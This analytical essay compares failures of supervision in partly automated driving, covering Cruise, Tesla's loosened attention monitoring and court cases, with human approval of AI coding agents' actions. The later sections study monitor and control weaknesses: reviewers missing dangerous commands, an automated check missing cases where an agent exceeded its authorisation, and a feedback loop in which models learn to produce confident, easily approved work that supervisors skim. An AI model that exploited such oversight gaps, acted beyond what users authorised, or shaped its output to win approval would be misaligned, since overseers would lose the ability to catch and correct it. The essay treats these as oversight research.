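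Cruise showed the DMV video of the crash the next day. The DMV said the footage ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

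The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the risk and the misrepresentation. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. The federal penalties came about a year later. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors ended the taxi programme in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the suspension was probably only one of the reasons.

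Cruise changed its behaviour within weeks because it could not operate without a permit, and the DMV could act without first proving a defect. The DMV used the same authority more narrowly in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways. But these permits cover only automated driving. Tesla's supervised software counts as driver assistance, so customers can use it on California's roads without a permit, and they far outnumber the cars Cruise ever had.

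### California's case over Tesla's names

California has some power over Tesla because its DMV also licenses companies to make and sell cars. In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla argued that it had always told drivers to stay attentive. The state legislature separately passed a law that year against marketing driver assistance as full autonomy.

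An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. In December the DMV adopted the decision but delayed the proposed 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to give the company time to comply. In February 2026 the DMV dropped the suspension, announcing that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving.

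That took three and a half years and came nine years after NHTSA had said the name was outside the scope of its investigation. Tesla eventually changed what it called the product because its sales in its largest American market were under threat. It is less clear whether the new wording makes drivers more attentive. It may reduce overtrust among new customers, but someone who has used the software daily for two years probably relies on experience more than on the name.

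### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays Electrek. The jury put most of the blame on McGee, the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, but it rejected the idea that a driver's duty to supervise frees the manufacturer of responsibility.

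The trial also brought out some crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. Litigation let the victims' lawyers examine the car and question Tesla's staff, which they couldn't have done with redacted federal records alone.

In February 2026, a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict (Ta Nea, *Καμπάνα σε Tesla*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough to conclude that the name "Autopilot" misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness. On 9 November, it was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

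Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeal court that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a similar argument and asked the court to at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court applied that cap to the $43 million in compensation, Tesla would owe about $172 million in total.

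The worry about innovation is reasonable when a company can't know what a jury will expect of it, but less so here. In 2017, 19 months before the crash, the NTSB asked carmakers to keep such systems off roads they weren't designed for, and the crash happened on one of those roads. The larger weakness of lawsuits is that a verdict comes too late to correct the product that caused the harm, though it can make the next company more careful. The jury ruled more than six years after the crash, on software that Tesla had long since replaced, and the appeal is still undecided.

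### Approval before use

Congress has argued over general rules for self-driving cars since 2017, when a bill passed the House but not the Senate. The SELF DRIVE Act that a House subcommittee advanced in February 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also let a company exempt as many as 90,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, up from 2,500. Senators Markey and Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would make companies define where their automated systems can safely drive and keep them there.

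Britain requires approval before a car can be used as self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it. The safety principles used to judge this must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how an authorised car drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for its driving while the system is in control. Regulators can suspend an authorisation. Companies that withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information can face criminal charges, and these offences would cover conduct like Cruise's. The Act also lets the government restrict words such as "self-driving" to authorised vehicles.

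A system that needs constant supervision can't pass the Act's test, so a company can't sell a car as self-driving and leave the customer responsible for its mistakes. But the authorisation scheme doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance, and drivers who use it can become complacent in Britain as easily as in America.

Kalra and Paddock found that test driving alone can't prove a low death rate, so regulators who approve cars in advance could still approve a dangerous one or delay a safe one. Advance approval doesn't guarantee openness either. According to Popa, the Dutch authorities' file on Tesla's driver assistance is also sealed. The British government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, starting with smaller pilots, so the Act has no record yet to compare with the American one.

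## How lapses in supervision came to be accepted

Tesla has told its customers since 2015 that they must supervise the car. Many of them have stopped watching the road for a while without consequence, and Tesla has since stopped objecting in some situations. This bears on early release because a developer can get used to the faults that public use reveals, whereas the argument for releasing early assumes that the developer will fix them.

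### What Vaughan found at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had known for years about problems with the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers tried repeated fixes and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Hours before the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger took off at 36°F.

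Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but she told Times Higher Education that the actions she had mistaken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Engineers and managers had come to share a view of the seals that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". They reviewed the evidence before each flight, but they compared the latest damage with what they had accepted last time, so each step looked small even though the standard moved a long way over the years.

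Evidence of the same process elsewhere would look like this:

1. An organisation states a safety rule.
2. People repeatedly depart from it.
3. No disaster follows at once.
4. The organisation weakens the rule, or enforces it less.

A sensible decision to relax a rule can look much like a lapse from outside, since some rules really are stricter than they need to be. The difference is whether the company had good evidence before it relaxed the rule. It should first decide what result would show that the looser rule is safe, and then test that rule under the conditions it is about to allow before adopting it. A run of good luck isn't enough, as NASA's many safe returns were little evidence that it could launch safely in the cold.

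### How Tesla's monitoring changed

Tesla's written rule has stayed the same, and in 2023 it still required drivers to be ready to intervene at all times (Fortune, 2023). Tesla has tightened its enforcement of the rule at some times and loosened it at others.

| Date | Change | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Drivers who ignore repeated warnings lose Autopilot for the rest of the trip | Stricter |
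| By July 2023 | A setting lets Autopilot run for long periods without steering-wheel reminders | Looser, in cars where someone has enabled it |
| December 2023 | A recall makes warnings more prominent | Meant to be stricter |
| December 2025 | Full Self-Driving (FSD) tolerates phone use in some traffic | Looser |

Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience shouldn't have to see reminders to hold the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*). Experience is a poor reason to drop the reminders, because the IIHS and MIT studies found that drivers became less attentive as they got used to the automation. The drivers Musk agreed to exempt may therefore have needed reminders most.

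That July, NHTSA (2023) ordered Tesla to explain a setting, which Barchart calls "Elon mode", that suppressed the reminders. The agency worried that this "relaxation of controls" would make drivers less attentive, and that more of them would try to turn the setting on now that the public knew about it. It asked how many customers' cars had the setting enabled. Tesla may have meant the setting mainly for its own engineers, so its existence alone doesn't prove that Tesla had relaxed supervision widely.

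Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall was meant to reverse the trend, but NHTSA's investigators later wrote that they could find no difference between the warnings before and after it, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

By 2025 Tesla also used a cabin camera to monitor the driver's face and eyes, and could suspend a driver's access to FSD after five attention violations. The system could now often detect when a driver was looking at a phone, so Tesla could choose directly whether to allow it.

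In July 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would relax its requirement that drivers keep their eyes on the road "as we get confident about safety in different geographic areas", because the requirement had been "a common complaint" (MarketBeat (2025)). Relaxing it after finding evidence of safety is justified, but complaints are a reason to want the change whatever the evidence shows. In November, he announced the result of a safety review before Tesla had carried it out, telling shareholders that within a month or two Tesla would "look at the safety statistics, but we will allow you to text and drive", as quoted in TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*.

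On 4 December a user asked whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (EVXL, 2025) pointed out that texting at the wheel was illegal in 49 states and that FSD was still a Level 2 system. *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (Teslarati, 2025), an informal trial the same day, found that the car allowed phone use without a reminder except in heavy congestion, when it prompted the driver to watch the road.

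In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged federal regulators to act after NBC News found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese report on his letter, says that some owners got around the camera with a folded banknote or sunglasses. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that tells drowsy drivers to stay focused while using FSD, which a tired person could read as advice to turn it on. The videos show that the camera doesn't reliably stop drivers from sleeping, though they can't show how common this is.

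Tesla's case fits most of Vaughan's pattern, with a fixed rule, many departures from it, and weaker enforcement. The pattern also involves an absence of disaster, which fits badly here. Most lapses end harmlessly, but NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla also tightened its rules twice, both times during or after a federal investigation of Autopilot crashes, while Vaughan described a steady decline at NASA. And Musk announced the change publicly, whereas NASA's engineers didn't notice their standards slipping.

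### Rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to the FSD beta. If the driver enabled it, the car could go through junctions with stop signs on every side without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could do this only if visibility was good, it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

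Tesla had copied a common human lapse, rolling through stop signs, into its product. It had plainly thought about the danger, but its safeguards relied on the car detecting everyone. A full stop is useful partly because it leaves time to notice someone the driver or the software has missed.

Tesla met NHTSA about the rolling-stop feature on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops, and Musk said there had been "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Fifteen months without a known crash is some evidence that the feature was safe, but the beta began with a small group of users, and Tesla's report doesn't include the number of rolling stops their cars had made.

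Tesla's defenders can fairly cite this recall as a sign that correction works. Tesla disabled the feature over the air, and Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022) lists the repair as 100% complete. That figure counts the cars repaired and does not measure how they drove afterwards. The larger FSD recall of February 2023 again included cars that did not come to a complete stop (Fortune (2023)), though the cause may have been different, since the 2022 behaviour was a deliberate feature. The episode shows that Tesla can remove a behaviour quickly once a regulator objects, but it is weaker evidence that Tesla would have done so unprompted.

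### The posts that NHTSA objected to

A company can also weaken a rule by praising people who ignore it. In April 2024 Tesla briefed NHTSA on how it told FSD drivers to stay vigilant, citing its manual, the car's screen and a YouTube video. On 14 May Gregory Magno, a division chief at the agency, emailed Tesla about seven posts from its X account over the previous six weeks. NHTSA published the email that November with its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

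In one post, Tesla promoted the story of a man who had used FSD to travel 13 miles to hospital during a heart attack. In another, it shared a video of a driver whose hands were off the wheel except when he answered the car's reminder with a thumbwheel. He said it was special to "sit back and let the car drive you". Tesla added that FSD could reduce fatigue. That post had 50.3 million views, against 212,500 for the YouTube video. (The two sites may count views differently, but the gap is enormous.)

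Magno thought such posts might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur or robotaxi. He also objected that a chat assistant on Tesla's website described FSD as designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". He called the posts "lost opportunities to temper enthusiasm" and asked Tesla to revisit its communications, but he attached no penalty to the request and accepted that Tesla could speak to the public as it saw fit.

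The complaint weakens Tesla's usual defence that it always tells drivers to pay attention, because customers were far more likely to see the posts than to read the manual. It doesn't show that any viewer drove less carefully.

### Could fewer reminders be safer?

Musk argues that strict reminders backfire. In January 2025 he told investors that people were switching FSD off and steering with their knees while they read their messages, so that "the computer doesn't yell at them" (Fortune (2025)). His argument is plausible. Mueller and colleagues found that Tesla's silent reminders could be needless and distracting. Dropping such a reminder may not make driving less safe when a camera can see the driver's eyes. Better software also makes some inattention tolerable.

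But permission to use a phone also affects drivers who used to put it away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 drivers in 100 switch FSD off to text and the other 90 watch the road. Suppose also that the risk is 1 for a driver watching the road, 3 for one texting with FSD on, and 6 for one texting while driving by hand. The total risk is then 150. If Tesla allows texting with FSD on, the combined risk of the first 10 falls from 60 to 30, but each of the other 90 who starts texting adds 2. The total falls only if fewer than 15 of them do.

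Nobody outside Tesla knows the real numbers. Electrek suspects that Tesla loosens monitoring to make its system feel more capable than it is, but the same actions would fit a company with good private evidence. These data would help to decide between the two readings:

- Tesla's internal safety analyses, with dates, to show whether the evidence came before each relaxation. NHTSA's 2023 order asked for Tesla's reasons for putting the setting in customers' cars, and for any lessons from driving with it.
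- Phone use and time spent looking away from the road, for each software version, including trips on which the driver switched FSD off.
- Crashes and near misses per mile under stricter and looser monitoring, on similar roads.

Tesla could produce the crash comparison by sending the looser version to a random half of its cars first. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that detecting a 20% difference in reported injuries from a fixed benchmark would take about 161 million miles, or 56 miles for each of the 2.88 million cars in NHTSA's FSD investigation. Comparing two groups would take several times as many miles, and many owners rarely use FSD, but a fleet of that size could probably drive enough.

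NHTSA asked Tesla in 2024 how often drivers had received warnings before and after the Autopilot recall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Probe Escalates With US Regulator’s Data Demands* (2024). Those counts alone can't show whether drivers became more attentive, because warnings also become less frequent when the car requires less attention. Outsiders may never see more informative data. In 2025, Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response to follow-up questions in the low-visibility investigation, so there is no public version (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025)).

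Until Tesla publishes such evidence, normalization of deviance is the better explanation for the phone decision, mainly because Musk promised the outcome before the review. The case for that explanation is much weaker for the steering-wheel reminders, because they were always a poor measure of attention.

### Who takes the blame

The driver remains responsible under Tesla's rule, however loosely Tesla enforces it. Elish (2019) named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

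One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot gave control back to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They responded badly, and American news reports focused on their errors, mentioning only further down that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

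Elish expects operators to take the blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have been able to prevent it, but she doesn't claim that they always do. She draws this from the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the software. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

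Within days of the 2018 Uber self-driving crash in Tempe, video of the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down was on television. The city's police chief said early on that Uber "would likely not be at fault", and in March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article.

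The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react, whereas that article asks whether anyone could reasonably respond in an instant. Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition implies, so it is hard to call her conviction simply misplaced blame.

The concept fits the difference in treatment much better. Uber's managers had removed safeguards, including the second operator, yet only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. This is probably partly because one person's lapse on camera is easier to prosecute than a series of decisions by many people. Elish calls this "the problem of many hands", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, and investigators published its software's failures within about two months.

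Tesla's tolerance of phone use could put many more people in a similar position. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) quotes a Tesla news site's complaint that the car now permits brief distractions while the driver keeps "100% of the risk". That overstates the driver's legal risk, since the Miami jury in the Benavides case held Tesla partly responsible, but the jury still put most of the blame on the driver. Police can also fine a driver for texting even if the car allows it.

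## Human approval of AI agents' actions: does attention decline in the same way?

People who supervise AI agents approve many actions without reading them properly. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, paid testers approved about 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and they did worse the longer they worked. Drivers also watched less as they got used to automation. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so a gradual loss of attention can explain only part of their failure to catch them.

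### Three ways to supervise an agent

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. The user can approve each action in advance, let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the finished work.

| Method | What the person sees | Time to react | Nearest driving counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
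| Approving each action | The proposed command, often without its effect | As long as they like, because the agent waits | A driver who confirms a lane change with the indicator |
| Watching and interrupting | A stream of commands, messages and file changes | Until the action takes effect, which may be almost at once | A Level 2 driver or Uber's test operator |
| Reviewing the result | The finished changes | As long as they like, but after the fact | A manager who watches a recording of the drive |

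A person approving an agent's action in advance has more time than a driver, because an agent can wait hours for an answer and a car at 65 mph can't stop in its lane to wait for one. But the approval prompt can leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). Prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files. If an agent asks to run a setup script, for example, even an attentive user can't tell from the prompt what the script does.

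Watching an agent work and interrupting it is the form of oversight most like Level 2 driving. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts, but in early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes. In the experiments Bainbridge cited, even motivated people could watch an uneventful display for only half an hour.

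Reviewing the result works well for programming, because people can test code and discard it before release, but reviewing can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

Agents can also stop to ask the user a question, much as a Waymo car contacts its remote staff. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In both cases, this helps only if the software detects that it needs help.

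Unlike a driver, who supervises one car, a person may supervise several agents at once. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to, though he returns to step-by-step review for work that affects other teams. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

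### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In the February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how supervision changed with experience, using Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

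One explanation is that people became complacent and stopped checking after weeks without a problem, as many drivers did. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it matters. This would be a sensible change if the approval prompts were mostly a nuisance and the users really were watching.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people were watching more closely. People who approve each action can refuse at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval (both figures are invented to fit the overall rates). If the share of sessions with automatic approval then rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watched more closely.

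Users' reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of these common reasons was specifically to stop something harmful, though some corrections may have done so.

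The comparison also involves different people. The most experienced users are unusually heavy users, since reaching 750 sessions within about five months of signing up takes around five a day. They may have trusted agents more from the start. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

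Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other developers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these estimates too, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people may supervise less closely where mistakes are harder to spot.

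Telling complacency from a better method of supervising requires knowing what share of harmful actions the supervisors missed, and NHTSA's crash files couldn't provide the equivalent figure for Autopilot. The study also offers little evidence that each better model makes people watch less. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, but they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model.

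### The experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic's later figures are more worrying. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

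The experiment tested carelessness directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The same commands went to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions before they run.

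| | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89% |
| Testers blocked, automated check allowed | 6 | 0.6% |
| Automated check blocked, testers allowed | 800 | 76% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on drivers and automation complacency also found that attention declines over time. But even at their early rate, the testers would have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Many apparently treated the prompt as a step to click through from the start. They were more like the third group in the Volvo study, which was highly distracted from the first week, than like drivers who slowly lose focus.

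The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers used a test environment, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline within a session is less certain than the overall result, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

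Anthropic also designed the comparison, used the result to justify changing its own product, and has a commercial interest in agents that don't have to wait for people. Independent researchers should repeat the experiment with programmers working on their own projects before anyone relies on the exact figures. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the automated check would probably keep some advantage over a typical user.

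Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes systems, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work.

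### When more prompts make an agent less safe

If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking for approval more often can do harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. An automatic filter scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. In one version, the simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20% reliability.

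When the filter sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. The filter let some dangerous actions pass without review, but the reviewer was less tired when reviewing the rest.

This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. He also filled the set with hard cases. By his own labels, about two thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in an ordinary session. The simulation shows how extra supervision could backfire, but a developer can't use it to determine how many prompts are too many. Anthropic's testers also started far below the perfect reliability of a fresh reviewer in the model, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

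### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond tiredness and that "oversight degrades the overseer." A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anybody can follow, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill they need to recognise a bad step. The paper builds on Bainbridge, who made the same argument about plant operators.

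Its main addition is a possible feedback loop through training:

1. A tired supervisor approves an agent's work quickly, perhaps because the summary sounds confident.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next model.
3. The new model produces more of what people approve easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
4. Supervisors find this work easier to skim, and examine it less.

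This loop can weaken supervision without anyone intending it, if a developer uses approval as a measure of good work when it no longer reliably indicates that. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk but don't measure it. Their evidence is indirect, mainly research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them. A developer could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was right.

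Tesla had a similar loop, through management decisions instead of training, when Musk cited drivers' complaints as a reason to relax its attention rules.

The claim of lasting harm to people's abilities has less support than the claim of inattention. Much of the paper's evidence comes from studies of chatbots, essay writing and other kinds of automation, or from programmers' own accounts of struggling to concentrate. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show lasting harm either, since a decline over one session might disappear after a night's sleep. Showing that supervisors lose skill would require following them for months and testing them without the agent.

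The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The driving studies suggest another reason for doubt. Drivers adapted to Tesla's attention reminders within a month, but partly by learning how long they could safely ignore them.

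### Should agents follow the path of self-driving cars?

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) uses driving as a model for AI agents. In its account, cars progressed from simple driver assistance to full autonomy through gradual, supervised steps. Engineers found rare problems, companies explained the limits more clearly with each improvement, and drivers "learned when to rely on the system and when to take over." The paper argues that agents should likewise move through four stages, from giving advice, to sharing the work, to acting alone within constraints, and finally to full autonomy under human governance.

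The driving record contradicts much of this history. Drivers in the Volvo and Tesla studies became less attentive as they got used to the automation. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing only after the state threatened its licences. Cheng and colleagues give no crash or attention data to support their account of how drivers learned.

They also write that self-driving systems went through years of supervised testing before people trusted them on public roads. Much of that testing, including the test that killed Elaine Herzberg, took place on public roads.

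Waymo, the most successful driverless service, did not grow out of gradual improvements to driver assistance. It tested with trained specialists, but it had already abandoned features that relied on ordinary drivers as the backup.

Part of the proposal still holds despite this criticism. Cheng and colleagues want developers to reduce human involvement only after measurable improvements, and their third stage, independent work in a constrained setting with human review, resembles Waymo's approach. A developer doesn't have to release an agent in the risky middle range, where people still need to check its actions but have stopped doing so. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, rather than letting autonomy increase automatically with capability, much as a carmaker chooses which driving level to build.

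### Asking less often, and only about what matters

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is for agents to request approval only for risky or irreversible steps. Anthropic's February study classed 0.8% of the actions by other developers' agents as irreversible. If people had to approve only those, they would see about one request for every 125 actions and might read each one.

Rare approval requests should cause less trouble for an agent's supervisor than rare failures do for a driver, because the agent alerts the supervisor and waits for an answer, while the driver has to notice the failure unprompted. The supervisor may still have lost track of what the agent is doing, so each request has to include an explanation of the command's likely effect. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related changes so that a person can judge a whole piece of work at once.

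Someone still has to decide which actions are risky. Turan had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label the same 125 actions. The cautious persona called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. People might disagree less or more, but a developer can't assume the line between safe and risky actions is obvious.

### Letting software do the checking

Anthropic's remedy is to automate most of the approval with auto mode, which it introduced as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. For other actions, a quick filter flags anything suspicious for a slower check. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's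 actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The check makes mistakes too. In tests that Anthropic described before the August change, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Users know best what they have agreed to, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger and wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

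A careful person could therefore still improve on the software, but the testers in the experiment barely did. They blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. Anthropic says auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and whether it catches more than a person does depends on how careful that person is. The testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, and the software missed 11%. A user who switched to auto mode and stopped reviewing commands would let through about an eighth as many dangerous ones as the testers did, but someone who reliably caught 95% would lose protection by switching.

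Anthropic and Tesla both stopped insisting on a safeguard that users had been ignoring. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already began with permission checks off before Anthropic changed the default. But Anthropic replaced the prompts with another check and published test results when it made the change, whereas Musk promised to let drivers text before Tesla had reviewed the statistics. Outside firms also tested auto mode against attacks. However, the change is based mainly on a comparison with human reviewers that so far comes only from Anthropic.

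### Autonomy earned by record

A developer could also loosen supervision as an agent builds up a good record, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. This works only if the record reflects how safely the agent behaves, and approvals also depend on how closely the reviewer is paying attention. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If the reviewer rejects all ten, the agent's recorded error rate is 1%. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would reject only one or two, for a recorded rate of about 0.14%. The same agent would then seem seven times safer and be given more freedom because its reviewer was less attentive.

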